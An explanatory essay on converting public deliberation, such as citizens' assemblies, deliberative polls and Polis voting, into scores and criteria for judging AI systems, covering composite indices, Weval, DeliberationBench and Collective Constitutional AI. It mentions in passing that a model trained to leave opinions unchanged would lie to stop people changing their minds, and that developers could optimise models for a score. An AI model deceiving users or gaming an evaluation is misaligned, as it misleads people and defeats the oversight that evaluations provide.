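# Converting public deliberation into scores for AI systems

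## What public deliberation produces and what a single score needs

Public deliberation is a way to find out what people want after they have had time to learn about a question and discuss it with others. Since at least 2018, universities, companies and public bodies have used it for questions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when hospitals may use AI for diagnosis and how chatbots should behave. Much of the output is text, but the people who buy, regulate or train AI systems often want something shorter, ideally a number for ranking systems. Turning the text into a number requires choosing what to measure, how to put different kinds of measurements on one scale, and how much weight to give each, and these choices can change which system ranks first.

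### Three forms of deliberation

A minipublic is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble a population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are both minipublics. Organisers usually invite a large random sample and then draw the members from those who volunteer, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were willing and free to come for four days, and 40 took part. Random invitations do not correct for self-selection by themselves. Graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered and 49 per cent of the volunteers,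 and a weighted draw reduced their share to 37.5 per cent of the assembly.

The Swiss members spent their first day on ground rules and an introduction to AI. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters, which they cut to five on the third. On the fourth they drafted, debated and voted on proposals while an editor changed the wording on a screen in front of them. They finished with 20 proposals and formally approved only the French text. The proposals include a new federal office for AI, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatre. None of these three describes anything a tester could look for in an AI system.

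Minipublics mostly advise. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a study of assemblies as a model for decisions about data, the results do not always bind governments, though governments may have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews the recommendations and reports to the government.

In a deliberative poll the participants also hear experts and discuss, but they do not draft anything. They answer a questionnaire before and after the discussion, which records their considered opinions and how their views changed. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a poll that Meta, the owner of Facebook, held on the future of AI chatbots, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the discussion or the news changed people's views, but a control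 group that answers the questions without deliberating helps to separate the two. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* covers a poll with this design on three public uses of AI (relocating refugees, a welfare-to-work programme and parole), where participants became more supportive overall once they knew more about the cases. Although these results are already numbers, they are further from a score than they look, because they measure how people feel about a proposal and not how well any particular system meets it.

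Online statement voting collects opinions without a meeting. In Polis, a widely used tool, participants read short statements, vote to agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements. The software groups people who voted alike and identifies statements that have support across the groups. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports results from 61 people at a conference in Oxford, who cast 551 votes on 20 statements. They fell into three opinion groups, with some people left ungrouped. Ninety-seven per cent agreed that people dealing with a government service should always be able to reach a real person, and nobody disagreed. Forty-nine per cent agreed with offering imperfect AI tools to families who care for someone seriously ill, but this overall figure describes none of the groups, as agreement was 94 per cent in one, 15 per cent in another and zero in the third.

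Both results call for some caution. The voters were conference attendees, not a randomly selected sample. They cast 551 votes on 20 statements, an average of fewer than 28 per statement, so the eight-member third group can have supplied only a handful of votes on each. More importantly, Polis votes don't include reasons, so a vote can express a condition only if someone wrote that condition into the statement beforehand.

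### What a recommendation contains

A minipublic's recommendations convey more than votes do. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 jury of 30 people that met for 18 days, including 15 days online. The jurors were asked under what circumstances, if any, the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. They wrote 15 recommendations in their own words, with reasons. The tenth makes approval of an AI system depend on its performing "equal to or better than current standard health care practice".

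The jurors made this demand because they wanted accurate and specific detection and a measurable standard that would apply to every future system. (In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, but the jurors had little time for drafting and may have meant it more loosely.) They also required a system in use to keep meeting the standard at regular re-evaluations. The standard is relative to ordinary practice, so if ordinary practice improves, a system that passed last year can fail this year without having changed.

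The text also shows how strongly the jurors meant it. The tenth recommendation uses "must", while the twelfth, on open source software, only asks the authorities to "encourage and consider" it. The vote is another measure of strength. A recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and the tenth was unanimous. Other organisers use different thresholds; *From Clicks to Consensus* gives support of over 75 per cent as a common one for passing a recommendation on to policy-makers. An Irish jury on AI in healthcare recorded strength of support in more detail. Its 24 members voted on a scale of "Love it, Like it, Live with it, Lament it, Loathe it", and a recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent chose one of the first three (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*). A reader who learns only that a proposal passed cannot tell whether everyone loved it or could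 merely live with it.

Dissent is the part of a deliberation most easily lost when the result is reduced to a number. The Australian jury's eleventh recommendation asks that the data used to train medical AI represent the country's diversity. One juror objected to making this mandatory, because specialised datasets could suit people from minority groups better. Carter and colleagues read this as a disagreement about means among people who all wanted health equity. A score based on the diversity of training data would mark down systems trained on such specialised datasets, even though the juror who defended them shared that goal.

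Some conditions concern things outside the AI system, so testing the system cannot show whether they are met. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) describes a citizens' assembly of 78 people in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which met between April and June 2026. The members asked for an AI chatbot as the central contact point for questions about long-term care, but insisted that local people such as neighbourhood nurses supplement it.

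Other judgements hold only for a particular use. The two British juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* considered four scenarios: stroke, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. According to Carter and colleagues' summary, when asked whether AI should explain itself even if that made it less accurate, the jurors put accuracy first only in the health scenarios. A single figure for the value of explanation would therefore misreport their views in either the two health scenarios or the other two.

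### The composite score

A buyer comparing three products can't easily work from fifteen paragraphs of this kind, and some organisers of deliberation have started to shorten the results themselves. In 2025 the British innovation charity Nesta ran 36 workshops with 281 people on two AI tools for the public sector, one that analyses responses to government consultations and one that reduces paperwork for social workers. Each tool received an "AI Social Readiness" label, which still uses words to summarise public confidence and the safeguards that participants recommended.

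A composite score, or index, goes further. It is one number calculated from several indicators, where an indicator is a measurement that stands for one thing people care about, such as the percentage of answers that are correct. In its basic form the calculation is a weighted sum:

composite score = (w₁ × I₁) + (w₂ × I₂) + … + (wₙ × Iₙ)

Each I is an indicator after normalisation, which puts indicators with different units or ranges on a common scale. Each w is the weight that multiplies an indicator. If the weights add up to 1, the score stays on the same scale as the indicators, and if they are also equal, the score is the plain average.

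The best-known guide to building such scores is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It concerns indices that rank countries, on competitiveness or sustainability for instance, but the procedure carries over. It has ten steps:

1. Theoretical framework: define what the index is about and divide it into parts.
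2. Data selection: choose indicators that are sound, measurable and relevant, with substitutes where data are scarce.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the gaps, and how reliable the estimates are.
4. Multivariate analysis: study how the indicators move together, and whether the pattern fits the framework.
5. Normalisation: make the indicators comparable, watching for extreme values.
6. Weighting and aggregation: set the weights, choose the rule for combining, and decide whether a good result on one indicator may make up for a bad one on another.
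7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: find which choices or errors change the scores or ranks, and by how much.
8. Back to the data: take the score apart again to see what drives it.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the score with related measures.
10. Visualisation: present the result clearly and accurately.

The OECD calls this an ideal sequence and stresses that a choice at one step can constrain the others. It wants experts and stakeholders involved in the first two steps, and it says the framework should start from what is desirable to measure, not from the data available. A minipublic has most to offer here, because its members have spent days considering what is desirable. The third step is probably easier for AI systems than for countries, because a missing figure for a chatbot can often be obtained by running the test, while a missing national statistic may never have existed.

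The OECD gives arguments for and against building a composite. A composite can summarise a complex reality for decision-makers, and the public finds it easier to interpret than many separate indicators. It also shows progress over time and draws attention to a subject, which helps citizens hold someone to account. But a badly built composite can mislead, and even a sound one can lead users to simplistic conclusions. People can design one to support a policy they already favour, and the choice of indicators and weights can become a political dispute. An index that leaves out whatever is hard to measure can result in bad policy. Finally, the OECD warns that a composite "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent.

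The handbook quotes an account of two camps but does not settle their dispute. Supporters of a single summary figure believe that it captures something real and attracts the attention of the media and policy-makers. Opponents would publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The OECD concedes that building a composite depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules, and it justifies composites by their fitness for purpose and acceptance by peers. Acceptance by other modellers seems a rather weak test for a score that is supposed to express what an assembly asked for.

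### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a city wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about city services. A citizens' assembly recommends that the assistant answer correctly, tell people how to reach a human reviewer, and direct people in crisis to help. The assembly adds that the city must not use an assistant that fails more than one in twenty people in crisis.

Three assistants are available. Testers measure how often each one answers correctly (accuracy), how often it explains how to reach a human reviewer when it should (recourse), and how often it directs a person in crisis to help (crisis handling). All three indicators are percentages and higher is better on each, so the city first tries weighting them equally, without rescaling.

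| Assistant (invented) | Accuracy | Recourse | Crisis handling | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 50 | 90 | 78.3 |
| B | 85 | 70 | 98 | 84.3 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 80 | 85.0 |

C wins, beating B by two thirds of a point. It scores 5 points higher than B on accuracy and 15 higher on recourse, but 18 lower on crisis handling. Its total is therefore 2 points higher, and dividing that by three gives the margin.

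But C fails 20 in every 100 people in crisis, and the assembly's limit was 5. A fails 10 and B fails 2, so B is the only assistant the city may use under the third recommendation. The arithmetic is right and the construction is fully transparent, since anyone can see C's 80 in the table, but the ranking still puts C first and B second.

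## Choosing what the score will measure

The three percentages in the invented example all measure how often an assistant does something the assembly asked for. A score can also measure how closely a system's decisions resemble those of a panel of citizens, or how closely its influence on users resembles that of a deliberation. Each design compares the system with a different product of deliberation, so a system could do well on one and badly on another.

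| Design | What evaluators look at | Yardstick | What a high score means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance | The system's answers | Criteria that the public helped to write | The answers do what the criteria ask |
| Resemblance to a panel | The system's decisions and reasons on set cases | A panel's decisions and reasons on the same cases | The system judges much as the panel did |
| Resemblance to opinion change | How users' opinions shift after they talk to the system | How participants' opinions shifted in a deliberative poll | The system tends to move opinions in the directions that deliberation did |

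### Compliance with criteria the public helped to write

A criterion is a single standard, drawn from the recommendations, by which evaluators judge an AI system. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has built a pipeline to turn public discussion into scores on such criteria. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of its work in 2025, reports six "Global Dialogues" that year, with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Participants were widely concerned about fairness and misinformation, and strongly preferred systems that explain themselves and offer recourse. The organisation's testing platform, Weval, is meant to turn such priorities into tests of AI models.

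A Weval test is a set of prompts, each with a list of things a good response should do. In one example from Weval's documentation, a user wants help with taxes, and the model should ask "at least one clarifying question before giving suggestions". Another AI model, called a judge model, rates how fully the response meets each point, usually on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Weval uses two judge models by default and averages the results across prompts.

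The advantage of this design is that people can see what makes up a score. A developer whose model scores 0.25 on asking clarifying questions knows what to fix, and a critic can read the criterion and object to it. But a Weval score is not always based on public deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* explains that the platform also lets experts such as doctors and teachers set the criteria. According to Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations*, Factum, a local partner, supplied the prompts for a test about Sri Lanka, and Google's Gemini Deep Research assembled the criteria. Another test takes its criteria from the Geneva Conventions. These may be good tests, but a high score on them is not evidence that a model does what the public wants.

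The Collective Intelligence Project's exercise on political bias did start with the public. About 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a deliberative process that produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria. The organisation argues that no group of experts could write a definition of bias that every side would accept, and it reports "over 70% consensus across political groups" on what political bias in AI is.

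It does not explain what that percentage counts. The figure could be the average share of participants who approved each criterion, or the share of criteria that won a majority in all three political groups, which would mean at least 75 of the 107. It could also be an entry requirement, so that a criterion entered the test only if more than 70 per cent of every group approved it. The entry requirement would be by far the strongest of these. If the figure is an average, a criterion could reach 70 per cent with the approval of 90 per cent of liberals, 80 per cent of moderates and only 40 per cent of conservatives, assuming the groups are the same size. The test would then treat the criterion as common ground even though most conservatives had not approved it.

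An earlier paper, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), is clearer about what people supported. It covers three trials in which members of the US public developed guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. It reports 75 to 81 per cent support for the guidelines overall, after a process that ended in a vote. That figure does not show how many people supported each clause.

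Developers also write criteria for political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tests whether OpenAI's models stay objective under provocation, using questions the company wrote in five tones, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A developer's score and a public one can be calculated the same way, but the public process gives people outside the company a reason to accept the choice of criteria. The strength of that reason depends on how good the evidence is that the participants agreed.

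### Resemblance to a panel's verdicts and reasons

Written criteria are less helpful when considerations conflict, such as when a court must weigh a defendant's circumstances against the harm done. An alternative is to have citizens decide such cases and see whether AI systems decide them the same way. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose this for AI that American public bodies buy, and call it "public reasoning fidelity". Kevin Frazier works on AI and law at the University of Texas, and Andrew Reddie works on public policy at Berkeley. Their essay reports no trial results.

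The process would run separately for each field of use, such as policing or the courts. A committee of experts and members of the public would write hypothetical cases and assemble the facts and competing arguments for each. A panel, drawn by lot to mirror the population concerned, would study this material, decide each case and give its reasons. For a model used in immigration decisions, the panel should reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. The AI models would receive the same material, but the cases would stay sealed until the test so that developers could not train on them.

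The committee then checks whether each model reached a similar outcome to the panel's and whether its reasoning reflects the same concerns, priorities and limits. A model that reaches the panel's outcome for reasons the panel rejects should score lower than one that matches both the outcome and the reasoning, because a judge's or official's explanation affects how later cases are decided. The model that matches the panel most closely would get a significant preference when the government buys AI for that field.

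Frazier and Reddie do not give a formula for combining outcomes with reasons, or a rule for divided panels. If 55 of 100 panel members would grant a claim and 45 would refuse it, a model can agree with at most 55 per cent of the panel. A low score might therefore reflect a hard case rather than unusual judgement by the model.

They concede several weaknesses. The most serious is that the score rewards similarity to the panel's answers, not quality. If the panel is mistaken, a model that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that reasons its way to a better answer. Developers would also optimise for the score once contracts depended on it, an instance of Goodhart's law, and might neglect ways of making models reason better than the public. They reply in part that the score should only reveal divergence, which officials may then decide is justified by the law or by technical facts. This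 is reasonable, but it fits poorly with giving the closest match a significant preference in procurement.

Another danger is that policy proposals could become too similar if officials adopt their model's way of reasoning and the government chooses models that reason like the public. Frazier and Reddie want the process designed to prevent this, but they offer no specific mechanism.

The public has no single view on abortion, firearms or immigration for a model to resemble, and almost nobody holds the average of the opposing views. On these issues, evaluators would ask whether a model can present each side's reasoning fairly, instead of whether it matches the public. That seems right to both methodical buyers and partisans only if someone first defines "fairly", and the evaluators would then be writing criteria and checking compliance again.

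Technical subjects cause a different problem, because a lay panel has little to offer on questions such as how much capital a regional bank should hold. The paper proposes that the committee explain the facts and arguments and the panel weigh them. It admits that in the most specialised fields the panel will follow whichever expert framing persuades it, so the score will partly measure agreement with the committee. An appointed commission would oversee the process. To protect it from political capture, the paper proposes borrowing rules from the US Sentencing Commission. No party could hold more than a bare majority of seats, members would serve staggered six-year terms, and the government could remove them only for cause.

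The format of the test may matter as much as the panel. Frazier and Reddie cite a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers to the vast majority of policy questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports that the large effect disappeared when the prompts were formatted differently, though a slight left lean remained under more realistic conditions. A comparison with a citizens' panel could have the same kind of error, even if the citizens were sampled perfectly.

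### Resemblance to the change that deliberation causes

People sometimes change their political opinions after talking to a chatbot, and it is hard to say which of these changes are good. Rewarding models for having no effect on people's opinions would not work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* points out that a model trained this way would lie to stop people from changing their minds.

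Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) instead use deliberative polls as the standard in *DeliberationBench*. They regard the opinion changes in these polls as a legitimate kind of influence because participants get balanced information and talk to people who disagree with them. People who disagree about tax can still agree that this is a fair way to make up their minds about it.

The benchmark takes its data from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 that covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbots. For the new experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their opinions on the proposals within one topic, had a text conversation with one of six AI models, and gave their opinions again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each participant had a 75 per cent chance of discussing the policy topic. Those who didn't formed a control group and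 talked about travel.

The scoring rule uses two numbers for each proposal:

P = average opinion after the deliberative poll − average opinion before it

M = average opinion after the AI conversation − average opinion before it

The correlation measures whether M tends to be higher for the proposals where P is higher. A correlation of 1 means the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A negative correlation means the model tends to raise support most where deliberation raised it least. The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the changes, so a model that moved opinions three times as far as deliberation did on every proposal would score the same as one that moved them equally far.

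Hewitt and colleagues found a positive relationship for the proposals on US policy (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were none. The control group showed no significant relationship for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26), and the authors conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. They are probably right, but the control group was about a third as large as the other group, which makes a relationship harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be better evidence.

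The averages also don't show that opinions moved closer together in the deliberative polls but not in the AI conversations. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions, a measure of spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on US policy and 0.10 on chatbots, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations. The models' replies may have been more agreeable than those of people with opposing views, but the study did not test this explanation. Either way, a model can score well on the averages without bringing opinions closer together, which is one of the main benefits of talking to people who disagree.

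These results would be of little use to a buyer, because the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions. Users did rate the conversations differently, placing GPT-5 below the others on most qualities. The designers never intended the benchmark to identify the best model. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they do not regard a correlation of 1 as the ideal, but that a correlation of zero or below is a cause for concern. A model could move people in the same direction as deliberation by using faulty arguments, or in the opposite direction by giving them better information than the poll did. The designers therefore advise against optimising models for the benchmark, and recommend running it alongside tests of whether models lead people to true beliefs and represent different viewpoints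 fairly.

The benchmark also needs regular updates. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their data come from the United States, and experts had to choose what went into the polls' briefing materials. New polls could supply current data. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Each new AI model also requires a new experiment, and newer models have already replaced most of the six tested. The benchmark's designers plan to simulate users and to recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would be cheaper, but a routine pass would then depend on how accurately the simulation predicts people's responses.

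### Publishing something other than one number

All of these designs can produce a single figure, but sometimes it is better not to publish one, as with political bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic as conceding that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it. Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, and rates the responses on separate criteria: whether the model helps both sides equally, whether it engages with opposing views, and how often it refuses to answer. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives results for six models, and their order depends on the measure. To combine the measures, Anthropic would have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one lopsided answer. A single score would hide that decision from most readers, who would see only which model was "least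 biased".

A profile, which reports each result separately, suits buyers with different needs. An office that only answers questions about recycling might sensibly choose the invented assistant A for its accuracy, while a housing service that hears from desperate people should not. But buyers who use a profile still have to weigh the results against each other. An official who picks C from the table has weighed recourse against crisis handling without writing the weights down. Losing bidders who are entitled to an explanation can challenge a published formula more easily than an official's overall impression.

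Profiles need to be tested as carefully as composite scores. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* warns that prompt wording and technical settings can change results substantially, and that comparisons between models are questionable when evaluators don't document these choices. Separating the results makes it easier to see where two models differ, but it doesn't help readers tell whether the difference is real.

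Pass-or-fail conditions suit regulators, who usually need to decide whether a product is acceptable, not whether it is the best. They also suit recommendations that contain a limit. The invented assembly's limit on crisis failures is a floor, a minimum on one criterion that an assistant must meet regardless of its other results. Since only B meets it, the city can choose without weighting the criteria. If two assistants passed, the city would need another way to choose between them. A floor also gives developers no reason to improve once they are above it.

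Conditions are only useful if someone sets a threshold for meeting them. According to Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, a US government memorandum requires all AI that federal agencies buy to satisfy two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Frazier and Reddie point out that it is unclear how skewed a model's answers must be before an agency should reject it. Without a threshold, two agencies could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite decisions.

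A developer can also change the written rules for its models. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation inside the company and a reference point for critics outside it. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

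The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with the Model Spec as one AI model interpreted it, not how well ChatGPT follows the document. If the figure counts pairs of responses, the baseline is 50 per cent, because a random ranking would agree with people half the time.

OpenAI made more use of the disagreements. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes by hand. This was slower, but the researcher inferred that people would want models to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated procedure missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that someone judging a single prompt would not see, such as large-scale manipulation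 enabled by a permissive rule.

The survey involved much less deliberation than a citizens' assembly, and OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh principles against each other and never checked the final proposals. The company also kept the decision. Still, a list of disputed rules is more useful to a developer than an agreement rate, because the developer can rewrite a rule. It is less useful to a buyer, who needs to know how the model actually behaves, because a specification describes intended behaviour.

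### Which questions a lay panel can answer

All of these options depend on giving the public questions it can answer well. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it. They can also set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure or choosing the response to an emergency, which require speed and often specialised or sensitive information. The argument rests on the nature of the tasks rather than on evidence of how assemblies performed, but it seems broadly right. The Australian jurors, for example, could require medical AI to be at least as good as current practice without knowing how accurate current practice was.

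In the invented city, the assembly should decide whether failing one in twenty people in crisis is tolerable, and a statistician should decide how many test conversations are needed to tell a 4 per cent failure rate from a 6 per cent one. Some questions need both. For example, if an assistant gives a desperate person a telephone number but doesn't encourage them to call it, the testers have to know whether the assembly would count that as directing someone to help.

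## Turning recommendations into criteria

Testers can't work directly from an assembly's text. Someone has to edit it into criteria first, usually in five steps:

1. Code the text: split it into single demands and label each with its subject, its force ("must" or "should"), its conditions, its reasons and any dissent.
2. Merge demands that duplicate one another.
3. Set a threshold of agreement and drop the demands that fall below it.
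4. Rewrite each remaining demand as something a tester can check.
5. Keep a record that links each criterion to its source and notes what the editors changed.

The invented city's third recommendation has a subject (people in crisis), a force ("must not"), a limit (one in twenty) and a consequence (the city may not use the assistant). A coder who files it only under "crisis handling" keeps the subject but loses the other three.

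### Coding by hand or by language model

Two people can code a jury's fifteen recommendations by hand and compare their results, but an online process with thousands of comments needs a larger team or a language model. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using models to condense and sort contributions, but warns that their summaries often under-represent minority views.

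*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models' summaries represent people's opinions. For each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in total. Five language models turned samples of these into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote down their own opinion and then rated how well the summary represented it. They also rated how informative, neutral and suitable for policy-making the summary was. The researchers trained a small model to predict such ratings and used it to grade summaries by 18 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average grades ran from 0.55 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. Summaries got better as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100.

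For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and looked for minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find the tenth of opinions with the most unusual content. The average gap for this group was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods mostly identified different people. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minorities doesn't explain the result.

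These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best and worst models were also only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on representativeness. Holding a minority view could therefore lower a participant's representativeness score by about as much as using the worst summariser instead of the best. Some of the gap may come from the grading model, whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. It could have marked summaries down for omitting unusual opinions that they did cover. Either way, a team that codes with a language model should check by hand that every recorded dissent is still in the output.

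### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to take public statements all the way into an AI system. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. They used Constitutional AI, a training method based on a list of written principles called a constitution. A grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give responses like the chosen one. The principles therefore serve as criteria, although the project used them for training and not for a published score.

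A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them on race, which it didn't track. Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it, because pilots without this filter produced confused and off-topic statements. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. This is weak support, because many people who have heard of a product have neither read about it nor discussed it.

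Participants voted on statements in Polis, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements before agreement played any part, leaving 275. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. Many of the rejected statements were duplicates, nonsense or abuse. Others were clear demands that training on principles could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, mentions another that would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. A developer has reason to leave such demands out of a training document, but a regulator could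 act on them, so editors should list them separately instead of deleting them.

### Measuring agreement across groups

The simplest threshold uses pooled agreement, the share of all voters who agree with a statement. Its weakness is that a large group can outvote a small one. The Anthropic project instead used Polis's own measure, group-aware consensus, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, in *Polis*, designed to help protect minority dissent. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into two to five groups. It then estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares:

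group-aware consensus = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

P = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep statements with very few votes from scoring too high. If one person in a group has voted and agreed, P is 0.67 instead of 1.

The table compares this product with two alternatives for 100 voters split into groups of 70 and 30, leaving out the small correction. Statements 1 and 2 are invented. The figures for statements 3 and 4 come from *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to show a peculiarity of the product.

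| Statement | Agreement in group of 70 | Agreement in group of 30 | Pooled agreement | Product | Lowest group's agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 72% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 60% |
| 4 | 43% | 100% | 60% | 0.43 | 43% |

Pooled agreement ranks statement 1 first, even though 21 of the 30 people in the smaller group don't support it. The product ranks it last, but narrowly ranks statement 4 first, even though most of the larger group doesn't support that one. As Blair and colleagues explain, for a given number of supporters the product is highest when equal numbers, not equal shares, come from each group. Statements 3 and 4 both have 60 supporters, and the product ranks statement 4 higher because it has 30 from each group.

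The last column shows what *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, which ranks statements by their support in the least favourable group. It puts statement 2 first, so the three measures produce three different winners. Max-min is the easiest to explain to the public, because a threshold of 60 per cent means that at least 60 per cent of every group agreed. But it ignores group size and depends entirely on the least agreeable group, so a hostile group of five people could block any statement. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, whose process relied on max-min, points out both limitations.

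The choice between the product and the minimum may not matter often. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two track each other closely in real Polis data with two opinion groups. A more serious problem is that both depend on how the software divides people. Blair and colleagues tested Polis's method on approval votes that researchers collected during the 2007 French presidential election. Unlike in the election, each voter could approve several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval of the leading candidates, at 47 per cent, but Polis's method ranked him eleventh out of twelve. When Blair and colleagues hid some of the votes, Polis's rankings became unstable, and with few votes left they could even run opposite to the rankings from the full data.

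Blair and colleagues propose scoring a statement without a fixed division of voters. For each of the other statements, they split the voters into those who approved it and those who didn't, and measure how well the statement being scored did on both sides. They then average the results. When votes were missing, this method was much more stable than using a fixed division.

Votes were also sparse in the Anthropic project. Participants cast 34 votes each on average, enough to cover at most about 12 per cent of the 275 remaining statements. The French result probably overstates the danger, because 12 per cent of 12 candidates is fewer than two votes per voter, and 34 votes are much better evidence of where someone belongs.

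The software found two groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. To set a threshold, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then went down the public list from the highest consensus until they had 95 ideas there too. The last statement included scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85 per cent agreement in both groups. No included statement could have less than 72 per cent agreement in either. This standard is demanding, but more of the public's statements would have been included if Anthropic's constitution had been longer. The same threshold would not suit a project with a different number of groups, because 85 per cent agreement in every group gives a score of 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five.

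*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The objection is too strong for the smaller opinion group, because statements also needed that group's support. But it holds for minorities that don't vote as a bloc. If people with disabilities are spread evenly across both groups, the other members can outvote them in both.

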